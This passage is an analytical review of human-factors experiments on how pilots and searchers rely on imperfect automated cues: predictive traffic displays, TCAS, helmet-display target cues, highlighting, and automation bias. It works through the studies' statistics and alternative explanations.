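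Airline crews seem to benefit from predictive displays too. In *Development and Demonstration of a Prototype Free Flight Cockpit Display*, Johnson, Battiste and colleagues (1997) compared a basic CDTI with an enhanced one in a NASA simulation. The enhanced display added graded alerts and tools for predicting paths. The ten crews kept a larger minimum distance from other aircraft and resolved alerts earlier when using it, but the improvement can't be credited to prediction alone because the alerts also changed.

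### When the prediction was occasionally wrong

The predictor in the second experiment of the 1999 paper was usually right, and pilots relied on it even when it was wrong. This was more reasonable than what Conejo's pilots did. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a predictor is right nine times in ten and the pilot's own estimate would be right eight times in ten. A pilot who can't tell the good predictions from the bad ones does best by following all of them, including the wrong ones. This argument doesn't apply to Conejo's pilots, because they were right far more often on their own than the highlights were, although they couldn't know this.

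Conejo's pilots, however, had a better chance of catching the error, at least when the true target was also in view. A traffic display shows a pilot one predicted path, which the pilot can't compare with the path the intruder will actually take. The best available check is to keep watching the intruder for the first sign of a turn or a change in its climb.

As with the highlights, only a comparison with pilots who have no predictor can show how much harm a wrong prediction did. An unexpected turn would surprise those pilots too, since they would probably also assume that the intruder would fly straight. Both groups would need to face the same manoeuvring intruders, and researchers would compare how close the aircraft came to each other.

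It is uncertain how much the rarity of failures affected pilots' performance. Wickens and Xu (2002), in *Automation Trust, Reliability and Attention*, reviewed experiments on imperfect automation and found only a weak link between how reliable an aid was and how much its failures harmed performance. They also separate the effect of the first failure from the effect of later ones. This matters here because a pilot who meets only a few wrong predictions has little chance to learn from them, and an average over those few may mostly reflect surprise. A warning in the instructions should reduce the surprise, but it gives pilots no practice in spotting the error.

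Pilots do adjust when a traffic aid makes frequent errors. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, had student pilots keep a cursor inside a box while they watched a small CDTI in the corner of the screen. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and an alert warned of aircraft that would come within 3 miles. The alert was right about 75% of the aircraft in both of their experiments, but the kind of error changed:

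| Out of 80 aircraft | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Missed conflicts | 10 | 4 |
| False alerts | 10 | 16 |
| Share of alerts that were right | 78% | 72% |
| Share of silences that were right | 71% | 82% |

(The last two rows follow from the counts for the alert with two states, on and off.)

In the second experiment, pilots complied less with the alerts and did better at the cursor task. Both changes were sensible, because the alert had become slightly less trustworthy when it went off and more trustworthy when it was silent. However, these pilots saw many errors in each session, and a ring marking the 3-mile limit on the display made it easier to judge an alert for themselves. Pilots who rarely see a wrong prediction have much less evidence for judging how far to trust the predictions.

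Wickens and Colcombe also explain why errors are hard to avoid on a CDTI. The display is meant for planning, so it has to predict further ahead than an emergency collision-avoidance system, and the other aircraft has more time to do something unexpected. A pilot can wait for a more reliable prediction, but this leaves less time to manoeuvre.

### Drawing attention to the predictor's inaccuracy

Wickens, Conejo and Gempler also tried a version of the display that drew attention to the predictor's inaccuracy. It reduced the pilots' visual workload but hardly changed how much they relied on the predictor.

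One plausible reason is that doubting a prediction doesn't give the pilot a better one. A pilot who distrusts the red hill can choose the hill beside it, but one who distrusts a predicted path has to extrapolate the path mentally, which the predictor was supposed to make unnecessary, and may arrive at the same straight line.

Pilots could instead keep following the prediction but leave a wider margin. Whether this counts as relying on it less depends on the measure. A pilot who still passes behind the predicted path, but stays five miles away instead of three, would seem to rely on the prediction fully if only the direction of the manoeuvre were measured. The distance, which is what matters for safety, would suggest caution.

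The drop in visual workload is also hard to interpret without knowing where pilots looked. It could mean that they found the information they needed more quickly, which would be an improvement, or that they checked the traffic less, which might be dangerous.

Wickens and Colcombe's experiments on alerts provide weaker evidence about predictors, because an alert doesn't draw a path for the pilot to steer around. One version of the alerts had a middle level, an amber border or a spoken "traffic traffic", for aircraft that would pass close to the 3-mile limit and were therefore difficult to judge. In the first experiment, pilots responded faster with three levels than with two when the cursor was easy to control, and slower when it was hard to control. Overall, three levels were no better than two. Pilots may need spare attention to use an alert that signals uncertainty.

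### Traffic displays in service

Airliners already carry a simpler traffic display as part of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). TCAS electronically scans the airspace around an aircraft, warns of possible intruders and recommends evasive manoeuvres (Flight Safety Foundation, 1992). Much of the US commercial fleet had the system by then. The recommended manoeuvre is vertical, such as "descend". The display shows roughly where the other aircraft is.

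The direction shown on the traffic display can be off by up to 30 degrees, depending on the scale the pilot has selected. That is one hour on the clock face pilots use to describe directions, so an aircraft shown at one o'clock could be anywhere between twelve and two. At five miles, a 30-degree error puts the symbol about 2.6 miles from the aircraft's actual position.

This imprecise cue can still help. If a pilot would otherwise have to search 180 degrees of sky, a symbol that narrows the search to a 60-degree band cuts the area by two-thirds, and would cut the search time by the same fraction if time is proportional to area. But the pilot has to search the whole band to get this benefit. A pilot who stares at the exact spot the symbol indicates, and concludes from the empty sky that the traffic has gone, would be worse off than this calculation suggests. And if a different aircraft is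 near that spot, the pilot may mistake it for the intruder, much as Conejo's pilots mistook one hill for another.

The symbol's movement can also mislead, because the display is centred on a moving aircraft. Suppose a pilot is flying north and another aircraft, at the same speed, is flying west. On the screen, the other aircraft's symbol slides diagonally down and to the left, as if it were flying south-west. Most TCAS displays have no line or trail to show its real course. They also generally don't identify the aircraft, and they don't show where its pilots intend to go or what a controller has told them to do.

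For these reasons, official guidance tells pilots that the TCAS traffic display is easy to misjudge and not suitable for keeping themselves apart from other aircraft. Controllers can make it clear that an aircraft should stay on its planned route by giving the crew a heading to fly.

The ban on using the display for this purpose is much stricter than anything in the free-flight experiments, where the pilots' whole task was to manoeuvre using the display. The ban makes sense because a TCAS display can show the intruder in the wrong position and does not draw its future path, so the pilot has to work out where it is going. Wickens and Morphew's simulated display showed the intruder's position without error and drew its future path.

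Pilots sometimes turn when the system has recommended only a climb or a descent. In one set of simulated approaches with another aircraft nearby, they turned about two-thirds of the time. They turned away from the other aircraft on 34% of approaches, towards it on 11%, and first one way and then the other on 23%. Pilots can turn for reasons other than the traffic display, such as habit, so these figures don't show how often the display misled them.

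A search found no documented case in which the TCAS display led a crew to look in the wrong part of the sky. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a crew that fails to spot an aircraft usually can't say why, and there may be no investigation if the aircraft pass safely.

The documented problems include crews who did not follow the system when it recommended a manoeuvre. One crew did not descend when instructed because traffic was climbing below them and they believed that descending towards it would increase the risk. Another crew, which had abandoned its landing, preferred to keep a departing aircraft in sight rather than follow the recommendation. Both crews acted on their own view of where the danger lay.

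## What do people overlook while they attend to a cue?

A correct cue can also do harm if it draws attention away from something more important that the system hasn't marked. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, measured this with a simulated helmet display. Participants found a nuclear device 72% of the time when it was near a soldier that the display had not cued, but only 53% of the time when it was near a tank that the display had cued. The cue always marked the tank correctly, and participants knew that the device took priority.

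Researchers usually attribute such misses to narrowed attention, or attentional tunnelling. The evidence that detection dropped is fairly strong, but it is less certain that tunnelling was the cause, because participants may have stopped searching once the cue had led them to a tank.

Similar worries arose earlier about head-up displays, which show flight symbols on glass in front of pilots so they don't have to look down. In 1980, Fischer, Haines and Price noted occasions when pilots failed to attend to both the symbols and the scene behind them. In *Attentional Limitations with Head-Up Displays*, McCann, Foyle and Johnston (1993) used a simulated runway approach to test the idea that people can't attend to the display and the world beyond it at the same time. A helmet display puts the symbols on a visor or eyepiece instead. If it tracks the wearer's head, it can also keep an arrow pointing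 towards a target or draw a frame around the target.

### A rare target near a routine one

Yeh and colleagues seated each participant in a small room with hilly terrain displayed on its walls. Special glasses added the symbols that a helmet display would show. Each search had four steps:

1. The participant looked across three walls for a tank, a soldier, a land mine or a nuclear device, without knowing which would be there.
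2. If there was a tank, an arrow pointed towards it. Once the tank came into view, the arrow changed into a frame (a lock-on reticle). Half of the mines had the same cue, and soldiers never did.
3. On one search in ten, a nuclear device was also present, within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. It never had a cue.
4. The participant pressed a button on finding a target, identified it as friend or foe if it was a tank or a soldier, and reported its compass bearing. The scene then went dark, so nobody could go back for a second target.

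While searching, participants also had to watch a bar on the display and press another button whenever it passed a marker.

The nuclear device was rare but not surprising, although the researchers call it "unexpected". Participants had read about it in the instructions and encountered one in practice, and each faced at least 20 more during the session. The researchers also made it stand out more from the terrain than the other targets did. Participants would probably have missed an object more often if nobody had warned them about it or if it had been better camouflaged.

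Participants had no good reason to search less carefully for the device when an arrow appeared. If the researchers split the devices evenly between tanks and soldiers, a device was present in a tenth of the searches with an arrow and a tenth of those without one.

Participants found nearly all of the tanks and soldiers when no device was present, and the cue greatly reduced the time they needed. However, the cue also lowered their detection of the device by 19 percentage points. The reported test (F = 15.51, p = 0.002) implies a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 30 points, so the drop could be modest or large, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. With a device present in one search in ten, a 19-point drop means about one extra missed device for every 50 searches with a cue.

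But some of the drop may come from the objects rather than the cues. The researchers compared devices near tanks, which always had a cue, with devices near soldiers, who never did. A tank might distract people from a nearby device even without an arrow pointing to the tank. Mines would have allowed a cleaner comparison because only half had a cue, but the researchers never placed a device near one.

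### Failing to notice, or stopping too soon

Each search ended with the first target the participant reported, so a device counted as found only if the participant noticed it before reporting the tank or the soldier. The arrow sped up the search for the tank, which left less time to notice the device.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that people have the same chance of noticing the device in every second they spend looking near it, with or without a cue. The probability of finding it within $t$ seconds is then

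$$P = 1 - e^{-ht}$$

where $h$ is the rate of noticing. A detection rate of 72% requires $ht = 1.27$, and one of 53% requires $ht = 0.76$. If participants spent about 1.7 times as long looking near the soldier as they did near the tank, the difference in time alone would explain the whole gap. Their attention wouldn't have to be any narrower when there was a cue.

When participants found a device near a cued tank, they found it slightly faster than they usually found the tank. They took longer to find devices near soldiers. These response times fit a race between the device and the tank, because a device near a tank had to be noticed quickly or not at all. Tunnelling could produce the same pattern, though, if people noticed the device only just before the arrow captured their attention.

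Yeh and colleagues recorded how long each target was in view, which might have helped to decide between the two accounts. If people missed the device more often near a cued tank even when it was in view for equally long, narrowed attention would be the better explanation. But in their results section, they used the viewing data only for the expected targets.

Even that comparison would have been imperfect, because the equipment tracked participants' heads but not their eyes. The researchers point out that a target could pass through the middle of the glasses while the wearer was looking elsewhere. Participants also missed uncued soldiers somewhat more often on the centre wall than on the side walls, so being straight ahead didn't guarantee detection.

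The theory that people attend to either the display or the world explains only part of the result. It could explain why a participant would miss the device while reading the arrow. But a participant who has reached the tank is already looking at the terrain, where the device is no more than 15 degrees away. If attention was too narrow at that point, it was fixed on one object in the world, not on the display.

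The danger to a pilot depends on whether people miss the device because they stop searching or because they fail to notice it. If they stop searching, the experiment overstates the danger, because most real searches let a pilot keep looking after reporting the tank, and the pilot may still find the device. The experiment would be a fairer guide to a fast attack run, in which the pilot has a few seconds to pick a target and no chance to look again.

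### Does it matter where the display draws the cue?

Half of the participants in the helmet experiment used a world-referenced display, which ties the symbols to places in the scene. Its frame surrounded the tank and moved across the visor as the wearer's head turned. The other half used a screen-referenced display, where the arrow stayed low in the field of view and changed into a frame in the same spot. From that frame, the wearer could tell that a target was somewhere in view, but not exactly where.

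Yeh and colleagues have only weak evidence for the claim in their abstract that the world-referenced display somewhat reduced the tunnelling. Across all the searches with a device, the two displays did not differ reliably (p = 0.40). The world-referenced display was better when the device was near a soldier (p = 0.05), but the similar trend near tanks was not significant.

The result near soldiers can't show that the display reduced the harm from cues, because there was no cue on those searches. The cost of a cue is

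$$\text{cost} = P(\text{device found} \mid \text{uncued soldier}) - P(\text{device found} \mid \text{cued tank})$$

Raising only the first term makes the loss larger. The world-referenced display may have helped people notice devices in general, which would be useful, but this is different from protecting them against tunnelling.

The researchers also favour a general explanation. A line that stays on the real horizon as the head moves may make the symbols seem part of the scene, so people can attend to both. They cite a 1995 study by Wickens and Long, in which a head-up display impaired the detection of unexpected events unless its symbols were aligned with the outside world.

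Participants were less accurate at telling friend from foe with world-referencing, and the Army participants took 0.6 seconds longer. To tell friend from foe, they had to see which way the tank or soldier was facing. The researchers had warned that a frame over the target could hide this kind of detail, which would make the marked object harder to check. But the effect applied to soldiers as well as tanks, and soldiers never had a frame, so something else must have contributed.

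In a second experiment, published with the first in 1999, the same three researchers compared a helmet display with a hand-held one. *Visual Search in Augmented Reality* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2022) summarizes this work and several later studies from the group. It reports that cues on the helmet display helped more than similar cues on a display below the line of sight, but that the helmet display made people worse at detecting small targets that had no cue. It describes this harm as smaller than the benefit.

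Warden and colleagues attribute the missed targets to "overlay clutter", meaning that symbols drawn over the scene make it harder to see what is behind or near them. Unlike tunnelling, this explanation doesn't require the person to be absorbed in the cue. It would explain why a hand-held display does less harm, since its symbols aren't in front of the scene.

Clutter explains the results of the first experiment less well. The extra symbol was low in the field of view on the screen-referenced display, away from the tank and the device, but right next to the device on the world-referenced display. If clutter caused the misses, people should have missed more devices with the world-referenced display, but they tended to miss fewer. Only eight people used each display, so this trend is weak evidence.

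Warden and colleagues also tested clutter directly in the room search whose average times were given earlier. They placed each cue either in the centre of the headset's view or about 15 degrees lower. When the cue was a picture of the target, participants were 2.2 seconds faster with it in the centre. Position made no reliable difference for an arrow or a small map. In their discussion, Warden and colleagues reverse these results and say that the central position helped with the arrow but not the picture. The test results show little sign that clutter slowed anyone down. But the participants were looking for one known object, so the experiment can't show whether clutter hides things that people aren't thinking about.

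*Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) reports three newer experiments in which a routine target was cued and a rarer, more important one was not. The results showed only a trend towards tunnelling, so the effect may be smaller or more dependent on the task than the drop from 72% to 53% suggests.

### Less reliable cues and more realistic scenes

If tunnelling comes from relying on the cue, it should shrink when the cue becomes less reliable. Yeh and Wickens (2000), in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, tested this with 16 military personnel who searched for camouflaged targets. Some targets had cues, which were 100% reliable in one condition and 75% in the other. As in the earlier experiment, cues helped people find expected targets but made them more likely to miss unexpected ones. People found an unexpected target near a cued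 object more often when the cues were 75% reliable.

In a 2001 account, the two researchers describe 16 military personnel piloting a simulated unmanned aircraft, with the same two reliability levels. The two accounts are similar enough that they may cover the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The later one adds that cueing also helped less at 75% reliability.

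People may have adjusted sensibly. Knowing that a cue might be wrong gives them a reason to look around, which makes them more likely to see the unexpected target. If so, they responded better than Conejo's pilots, who kept following highlights that were wrong more often than right. This is perhaps because people in the later experiment had a chance to learn how often the cue failed, but Conejo's task differed in too many other ways to be sure.

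The same prediction follows from the time account. People who doubt a cue inspect the marked object for longer before they respond, so the cue saves them less time and they have more time to notice something nearby. The time saved and the tendency to miss nearby things would therefore shrink together, as they did, even if doubting the cue did not broaden attention.

The experiment also varied how realistic the terrain looked. In the 2001 account, greater realism made people rely more on the cues when the cues were reliable. Yeh and Wickens reported in 2000 that realism did not directly influence trust. These findings are compatible, since a more detailed scene could lead people to rely more on a cue without trusting it more.

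It is also unclear whether realism increased reliance on the cue by making the image more convincing or by making the search harder. Realistic terrain has more rocks, shadows and vegetation that can resemble a camouflaged target. To test whether lifelike images cause excessive reliance, a designer would need to compare scenes that differ in realism but are equally hard to search without a cue.

Half of the participants steered through the terrain, and the other half watched a route someone else had steered. Whether they steered or watched did not directly influence their trust either. If the result holds, people who watch the video from an unmanned aircraft may trust its cues about as much as the person flying it does. But with eight people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

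### The first time a cue fails

An aid's first failure may do more harm than later ones, because the user has never seen it fail. Researchers call this the first-failure effect. We can learn little about it from the experiments on tunnelling, because the cues in the 1998 experiment never failed, and a cue that is 75% reliable fails so often that people soon get used to its failures.

If failures come at random, the probability that a person has seen none after $n$ cues is $r^n$, where $r$ is the cue's reliability:

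| Reliability | No failure in first 10 cues | No failure in first 50 cues |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6% | Less than 0.01% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

When cues are 75% reliable, nearly everyone has encountered a failure within ten cues, so the session average mostly describes people who know from experience that the cue can be wrong. A pilot who has seen 50 correct cues from a 99% reliable system has good reason to trust the display and no practice in catching its errors. The smaller tunnelling at 75% therefore can't be used to predict what happens when a cue that has always worked fails for the first time.

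The effect is hard to measure because each person can have only one first failure with a given aid, so an experiment with 16 people yields 16 observations. If eight of them followed the wrong cue, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 25% to 75%. Averaging over many failures per person gives a more precise figure, but that figure mostly reflects responses to later failures.

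On its first failure, a display might mark the wrong object or leave out one that it would normally mark. Participants missed the nuclear device even though the display was working as designed. It never cued a device, and participants could learn this, so the missing cue was not a malfunction.

### Missing something is different from following a wrong cue

Yeh and colleagues describe the missed devices as an indirect form of the "garden path" effect that Conejo and Wickens had studied, in which a wrong highlight misleads people. The two errors are related, since someone who relies heavily on a cue is probably at greater risk of both. But people who miss a device have followed a correct cue to a real target, while people misled by a wrong highlight accept something that isn't the target.

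| Study | Participants | Accuracy of the cue | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conejo, on ground targets | Student pilots | Wrong for most highlighted targets | Choosing the wrong target |
| Wickens, Conejo and Gempler, on traffic | Pilots | Occasionally wrong | Relying on a wrong predicted path |
| Yeh and colleagues | 8 civilians and 8 Army personnel | Always right | Missing an uncued nuclear device |
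| Yeh and Wickens | 16 military personnel | 100% or 75% reliable | Missing uncued, unexpected targets |

The last experiment could show both kinds of harm, because some of its cues failed. But a smaller average benefit from imperfect cues doesn't prove that people followed the wrong ones. Warden and colleagues point out that people may lose time by checking every cue carefully, or lose accuracy by accepting a wrong one. Only the error rate on trials with a wrong cue can distinguish slower checking from mistaken acceptance.

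Better intelligence or image recognition would reduce the number of wrong cues, but it wouldn't stop people from missing unmarked objects. It might even make this more common, given that Yeh and Wickens found more tunnelling with the more reliable cue. The expected harm from a cue can be written as

$$H = (1-r)\,a\,C_w + q\,m\,C_m$$

Here $r$ is the share of cues that are right, and $a$ is how much a wrong cue raises the chance of choosing a wrong target. The variable $q$ is the share of scenes with an important unmarked object, and $m$ is how much the cue raises the chance of missing it. The weights $C_w$ and $C_m$ represent how serious each error is. If every cue is right, the first term is zero but the second remains.

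This doesn't make unreliable cues a good idea. Conejo's results suggest that a wrong highlight raised the error rate by roughly 30 percentage points, which at 75% reliability would mean about 7.5 extra wrong choices in every 100 scenes. The 1998 experiment suggests that a perfect cue causes about 1.9 extra missed devices in every 100 scenes, if one scene in ten contains a device. Even if the less reliable cue removed all of the tunnelling, a missed device would have to be about four times as harmful as a wrong choice for the two cues to do equal harm. This ratio is only a rough guide because the figures come from different tasks, but they would have to be far off to favour the less reliable cue.

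The direct evidence that cues make people miss other targets comes from Yeh and colleagues' tests of university students, staff and Army personnel, not from trained pilots in a cockpit. Participants in the 2001 account controlled a simulated aircraft, but the researchers describe them only as military personnel. Studies of head-up displays more closely match cockpit conditions, but they mostly concern flight symbols rather than cues that mark a target.

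Experience may make people somewhat less likely to overlook things while they attend to a cue. The Army participants in the 1998 experiment had learned how to scan terrain, and they remembered the positions of targets better than the civilians did. But they were no faster or more accurate at finding mines, and the cue helped both groups about equally. Pilots have practised dividing their attention between instruments and the outside world, which might help them more than learning to scan terrain helped the Army participants. They also have to fly the aircraft while they search, which nobody in the experiment had to do.

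## Why would someone follow a cue they know can be wrong?

Someone who follows a cue decides first to look at the marked place and then to accept what is there. Looking there first is usually sensible, even if the cue is wrong more often than right, because it takes only a glance. Accepting the marked object without checking it is sensible only if the cue is right more often than the person would be alone. The highlights in Conejo's experiment were far less accurate than that.

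The most likely explanation for her pilots' choices is that they greatly overestimated how often the highlights were right, and so needed less evidence to accept a marked object. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people in another experiment followed false prompts from an aid whose accuracy they underestimated.

### Looking at the marked place first

Fisher, Coury and colleagues (1989), in *Minimizing the Time to Search Visual Displays*, modelled how office workers search long lists of options on a computer screen. They wanted to know which options a designer should highlight to minimize the average search time. In an experiment, they varied how many options were highlighted and how often the target was among them, and the search times were broadly consistent with the model.

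In the model, people check the highlighted options before the others. A simplified example, with a single highlight, shows why this is a good strategy. Suppose that a scene contains $N$ similar objects, one of which is the target, and that the highlight marks the target with probability $v$ (its validity). If the highlight is right, the searcher inspects one object. If it is wrong, the searcher rejects that object and then inspects, on average, $N/2$ of the others. The average number of inspections is therefore

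$$1 + \frac{(1-v)N}{2}$$

A searcher who ignores the highlight needs $(N+1)/2$ inspections on average to find the target among $N$ items. If the highlight is right with probability $v$, looking at it first saves an average of $(vN-1)/2$ inspections. This is a gain whenever $v$ is greater than $1/N$, which is how often a mark placed at random would be right.

| Validity of the highlight | Inspections with 4 objects | Inspections with 20 objects |
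|---|---|---|
| No highlight | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| 40% | 2.2 | 7 |
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

A highlight that is wrong 60% of the time still removes a third of the inspections when there are 20 objects to search, but almost none when there are four. Conejo's scenes had few similar objects, so they were closer to the four-object case. If inspecting each object took a third of a second, following the highlight would have saved her pilots about a tenth of a second.

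The experiments on highlighting fit this pattern fairly well. According to Conejo's review, people in the 1989 study by Fisher and colleagues found a word faster when the highlight was right 75% of the time than when it was right 25% of the time. Even at 25%, they were faster than with no highlighting. Fisher and Tan, whose highlights were right 50% of the time, found no such gain. They attributed the conflict to the complexity of the displays, since people lose little in a simple display by ignoring the highlight and searching everything. Tan and Fisher had already noted in *Highlighting and Search Strategy Considerations in Computer-Generated Displays* (1987) that highlighting could slow people down when there were few options. If looking at the highlighted option first saves only half an inspection, the time spent deciding whether to trust the highlight could cancel the gain.

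Fisher and Tan then tested the same people with highlights that were always right. They reasoned that if people always looked at the highlighted option first, they should respond equally fast in both experiments. This presumably applies only to trials with a correct highlight, since a wrong one forces a longer search. People were faster when the highlights were always right, which suggests that they sometimes searched elsewhere first when only 50% were right. But they may have looked at the highlighted option first in both experiments and taken longer to accept it when they knew it might be wrong. Practice could also have made them faster in the 100% experiment, because it came second.

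The effect of highlighting also depended on complexity in a test with more realistic screens. In *Display Format and Highlighting Validity Effects on Search Performance Using Complex Visual Displays*, Rudisill, O'Brien and colleagues had people look up values on two Space Shuttle displays, each in its existing, poorly organised format and in a tidier one. Half of the highlights were wrong. Conejo reports that correct highlights sped up searches of the poorly organised displays and that wrong ones barely slowed them. On the tidier displays, highlighting made no significant difference.

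People also seem to have some control over whether they look at a highlight first. Johnson, Liao and Tse (2003), in *The Effect of Symbology Location and Format on Attentional Deployment*, asked eight students to find one aircraft among nine on a traffic display, such as the only one on a collision course. About half of the symbols were bright, and the target was equally likely to be bright or dim. The students found bright targets no faster than dim ones, so they apparently didn't search the bright symbols first when brightness was uninformative. But a single red hill would be harder to ignore than one of several bright symbols, and the researchers didn't test colour or blinking.

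None of this explains why Conejo's pilots said "fire". A pilot who looks at the wrong hill sees something that fits much of the target's description. By contrast, a wrong highlight in a list of words only slows the reader down, because they can see at once that the word is wrong.

### Accepting what is there

A pilot who accepts every highlighted object without checking will be right with probability $v$, while one who ignores the highlights will be right with probability $u$, the unaided accuracy. In Conejo's experiment, $v$ was roughly 0.4 and $u$ roughly 0.8, so accepting every highlighted object would halve the pilot's accuracy. At these accuracies, a difficult search can justify looking at the highlighted object first, but not accepting it unchecked.

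A better strategy is to look at the highlighted object first, check it, and search elsewhere if it doesn't match. This strategy's accuracy is approximately

$$A = vh + (1-v)(1-f)u$$

where $h$ is the chance that the pilot accepts a correctly marked target and $f$ is the chance that the pilot accepts a wrongly marked object. Suppose that $h$ is 0.95. With the same values of $v$ and $u$, the pilot matches unaided accuracy only if $f$ is at most 0.125, so the pilot has to reject at least seven of every eight wrong highlights. Conejo's pilots were right on about half of the approaches with a wrong highlight. In this formula, that corresponds to $f$ of about 0.38, or accepting three in eight. (This is only a rough guide, because on many of those approaches the target was missing and there was nothing else to find.)

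But the pilots didn't know $v$ or $u$. To judge whether they behaved unreasonably, we need to know what they believed about the highlights and about themselves.

### What pilots' confidence suggests

The main explanations for accepting a wrong highlight make different predictions about how sure pilots should be of their choice:

| Explanation | Why the pilot accepts the marked object | Expected confidence in a wrong choice |
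|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the unaided task | Searching without the highlight would probably fail | Low, if the pilot knows how hard the task is |
| Low self-confidence | The pilot trusts their own memory even less than the highlight | Low |
| Shift in response bias | A marked object needs less evidence than an unmarked one | Fairly high, because the mark itself counts as evidence |
| Automation bias | The pilot skips or discounts other evidence | High, if the pilot notices no conflict |
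| Overestimated validity | The pilot thinks that highlights are nearly always right | High, about the same as with a correct highlight |

The pilots' measured confidence stayed about the same when the highlight was wrong. At face value, this counts against the first two explanations, but Conejo's scoring could have hidden a large drop.

The ratings are also a poor measure of self-confidence. Lee and Moray proposed in 1992 that whether people rely on automation depends on how much they trust it compared with how much they trust themselves. A pilot who thinks the highlight is right 60% of the time might still follow it if they think they would be right only 50% of the time alone. But Conejo asked pilots only how sure they were of the object they had chosen, after they had seen the highlight. A pilot who remembered the map poorly might feel quite sure once they saw that the red mark matched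 their guess.

Self-doubt is therefore still a plausible explanation, especially as the pilots had studied the map only briefly. An experimenter could test this by asking pilots beforehand how often they expect to find the target unaided and how often they expect the highlights to be right. If Lee and Moray are correct, the pilots who trust the highlights most relative to themselves should follow the largest number of wrong highlights.

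### Needing less evidence for a marked object

Signal detection theory, which researchers use to study how people tell a signal from noise, separates two reasons for a wrong choice. The pilot may be unable to tell the target from a foil, or may be too ready to say that an object is the target. Two rates are needed to distinguish them:

- The hit rate is the share of true targets that the pilot accepts.
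- The false-alarm rate is the share of other objects that the pilot accepts.

A pilot who sees the differences between hills more clearly will have more hits, fewer false alarms or both. Signal detection theory calls this an increase in sensitivity (written $d'$). A pilot who only becomes more willing to say "target" will have more hits but also more false alarms, which the theory calls a shift in response bias. Conejo suggests that her highlights shifted the bias, as cues to likely tumours did for radiologists.

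It is rational for pilots to require somewhat less evidence to accept a highlighted object, even if they know the highlight can be wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that an object is the target before the pilot examines it. If accepting a foil is as bad as rejecting the target, the pilot should accept the object when what they see is at least $(1-p)/p$ times as likely for a target as for a foil. This ratio is 3 for an unmarked hill that is one of four candidates ($p = 0.25$), but 1.5 for a hill marked by a highlight that is right 40% of the time. If the pilot thinks highlights are right 90% of the time, the ratio is 1/9, so they should accept the hill even if it looks somewhat more like a foil.

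To see how much this matters, suppose that $d'$ is 1.35, which means that a pilot with no bias would have a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 25%. Under the theory's standard assumptions, the best thresholds give these rates:

| What the pilot believes about the object | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% likely to be the target (unmarked, one of four) | 44% | 7% |
| 40% likely (marked, with the true validity known) | 65% | 16% |
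| 90% likely (marked, with the validity overestimated) | 99% | 83% |

A pilot who wrongly believed that the highlights were 90% valid would therefore accept 83% of the wrong ones, even if they examined every hill as carefully as before and reasoned correctly from what they saw. They would also be confident, because they counted the red mark as strong evidence.

The task's difficulty also matters, because a belief about the cue has most influence when the scene is ambiguous. If $d'$ were 3, an unbiased pilot would classify about 93% of objects correctly, and the same belief in 90% validity would lead the pilot to accept only 22% of the wrong highlights. Difficulty and response bias are therefore compatible explanations. This version of the difficulty explanation requires only that pilots be unsure enough for a highlight to change their decision, not that they be less accurate on their own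 than the highlights. It predicts that people will follow wrong cues more often when the targets are harder to recognise, which experiments can test directly by varying the difficulty.

Conejo's data fit this account but can't confirm it. She didn't report how often pilots accepted the same object with and without a red mark, so researchers can't calculate the shift. Even if they found one, they wouldn't know whether pilots had overestimated the highlights or deferred to them for some other reason.

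People don't always give an aid too much weight, either. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants made yes-or-no judgments with help from an aid that had a $d'$ of 3 and indicated how certain it was. They used its advice poorly, performing close to the least efficient strategies the researchers modelled for combining two opinions. Pairs of people working together were much more efficient. A general tendency to defer to machines therefore doesn't explain why people follow wrong highlights.

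### Learning how often the cue is right

The instructions in Conejo's study warned pilots that some highlights would be wrong, but pilots could have taken "some" to mean one in twenty. Without feedback, they had no way to correct an overestimate of how reliable the highlights were.

People adjust to an aid's accuracy when they get feedback. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled results from earlier experiments and found that when a larger share of alarms were right, people checked them less and more often complied without checking. In Schuler's own experiment, participants looked for threats in images while using a joystick to keep a moving object on target. They found out after each trial whether they had been right, and their behaviour moved towards the strategy Schuler had calculated to be the best available.

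That strategy did not always involve checking. Participants gave up some accuracy in finding threats so they could focus more on the joystick task. A pilot who is also flying low over hills may make the same trade. If the pilot has had a chance to learn how often the cue is wrong, which Conejo's pilots had not, this could be a sensible use of limited attention, even though it would look like complacency to an observer.

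### False prompts on an easy task

The best-known experiment on false prompts suggests that people will follow them even when they don't overestimate the aid. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published it in 1999. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press buttons when a gauge entered a red zone or when their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half of them had a computerised aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. Across 100 events, it gave 88 correct prompts, missed six events and gave six false prompts. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right, so they could have caught every error by glancing at them.

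Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six false prompts, or about 65%. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none. When the aid gave no prompt, they missed 41% of the events, compared with 3% of the same events for students without the aid.

These results are hard to explain by difficulty. The students without the aid rarely missed an event, so it can't have been hard to notice one, even with the joystick to manage. Students who thought the task was easy also followed more of the false prompts. (This may be because following prompts makes the task feel easy.)

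Overestimated reliability doesn't explain the results either, because the students thought about 82% of the aid's prompts were right, when the true figure was 94%. Students who thought the aid gave more false prompts did follow fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44), but this may be because students who caught more false prompts would naturally report more of them. Skitka's text describes the correlation the other way round, as if the students who found the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. Her table contradicts this, because the measure was how often students thought the aid was wrong.

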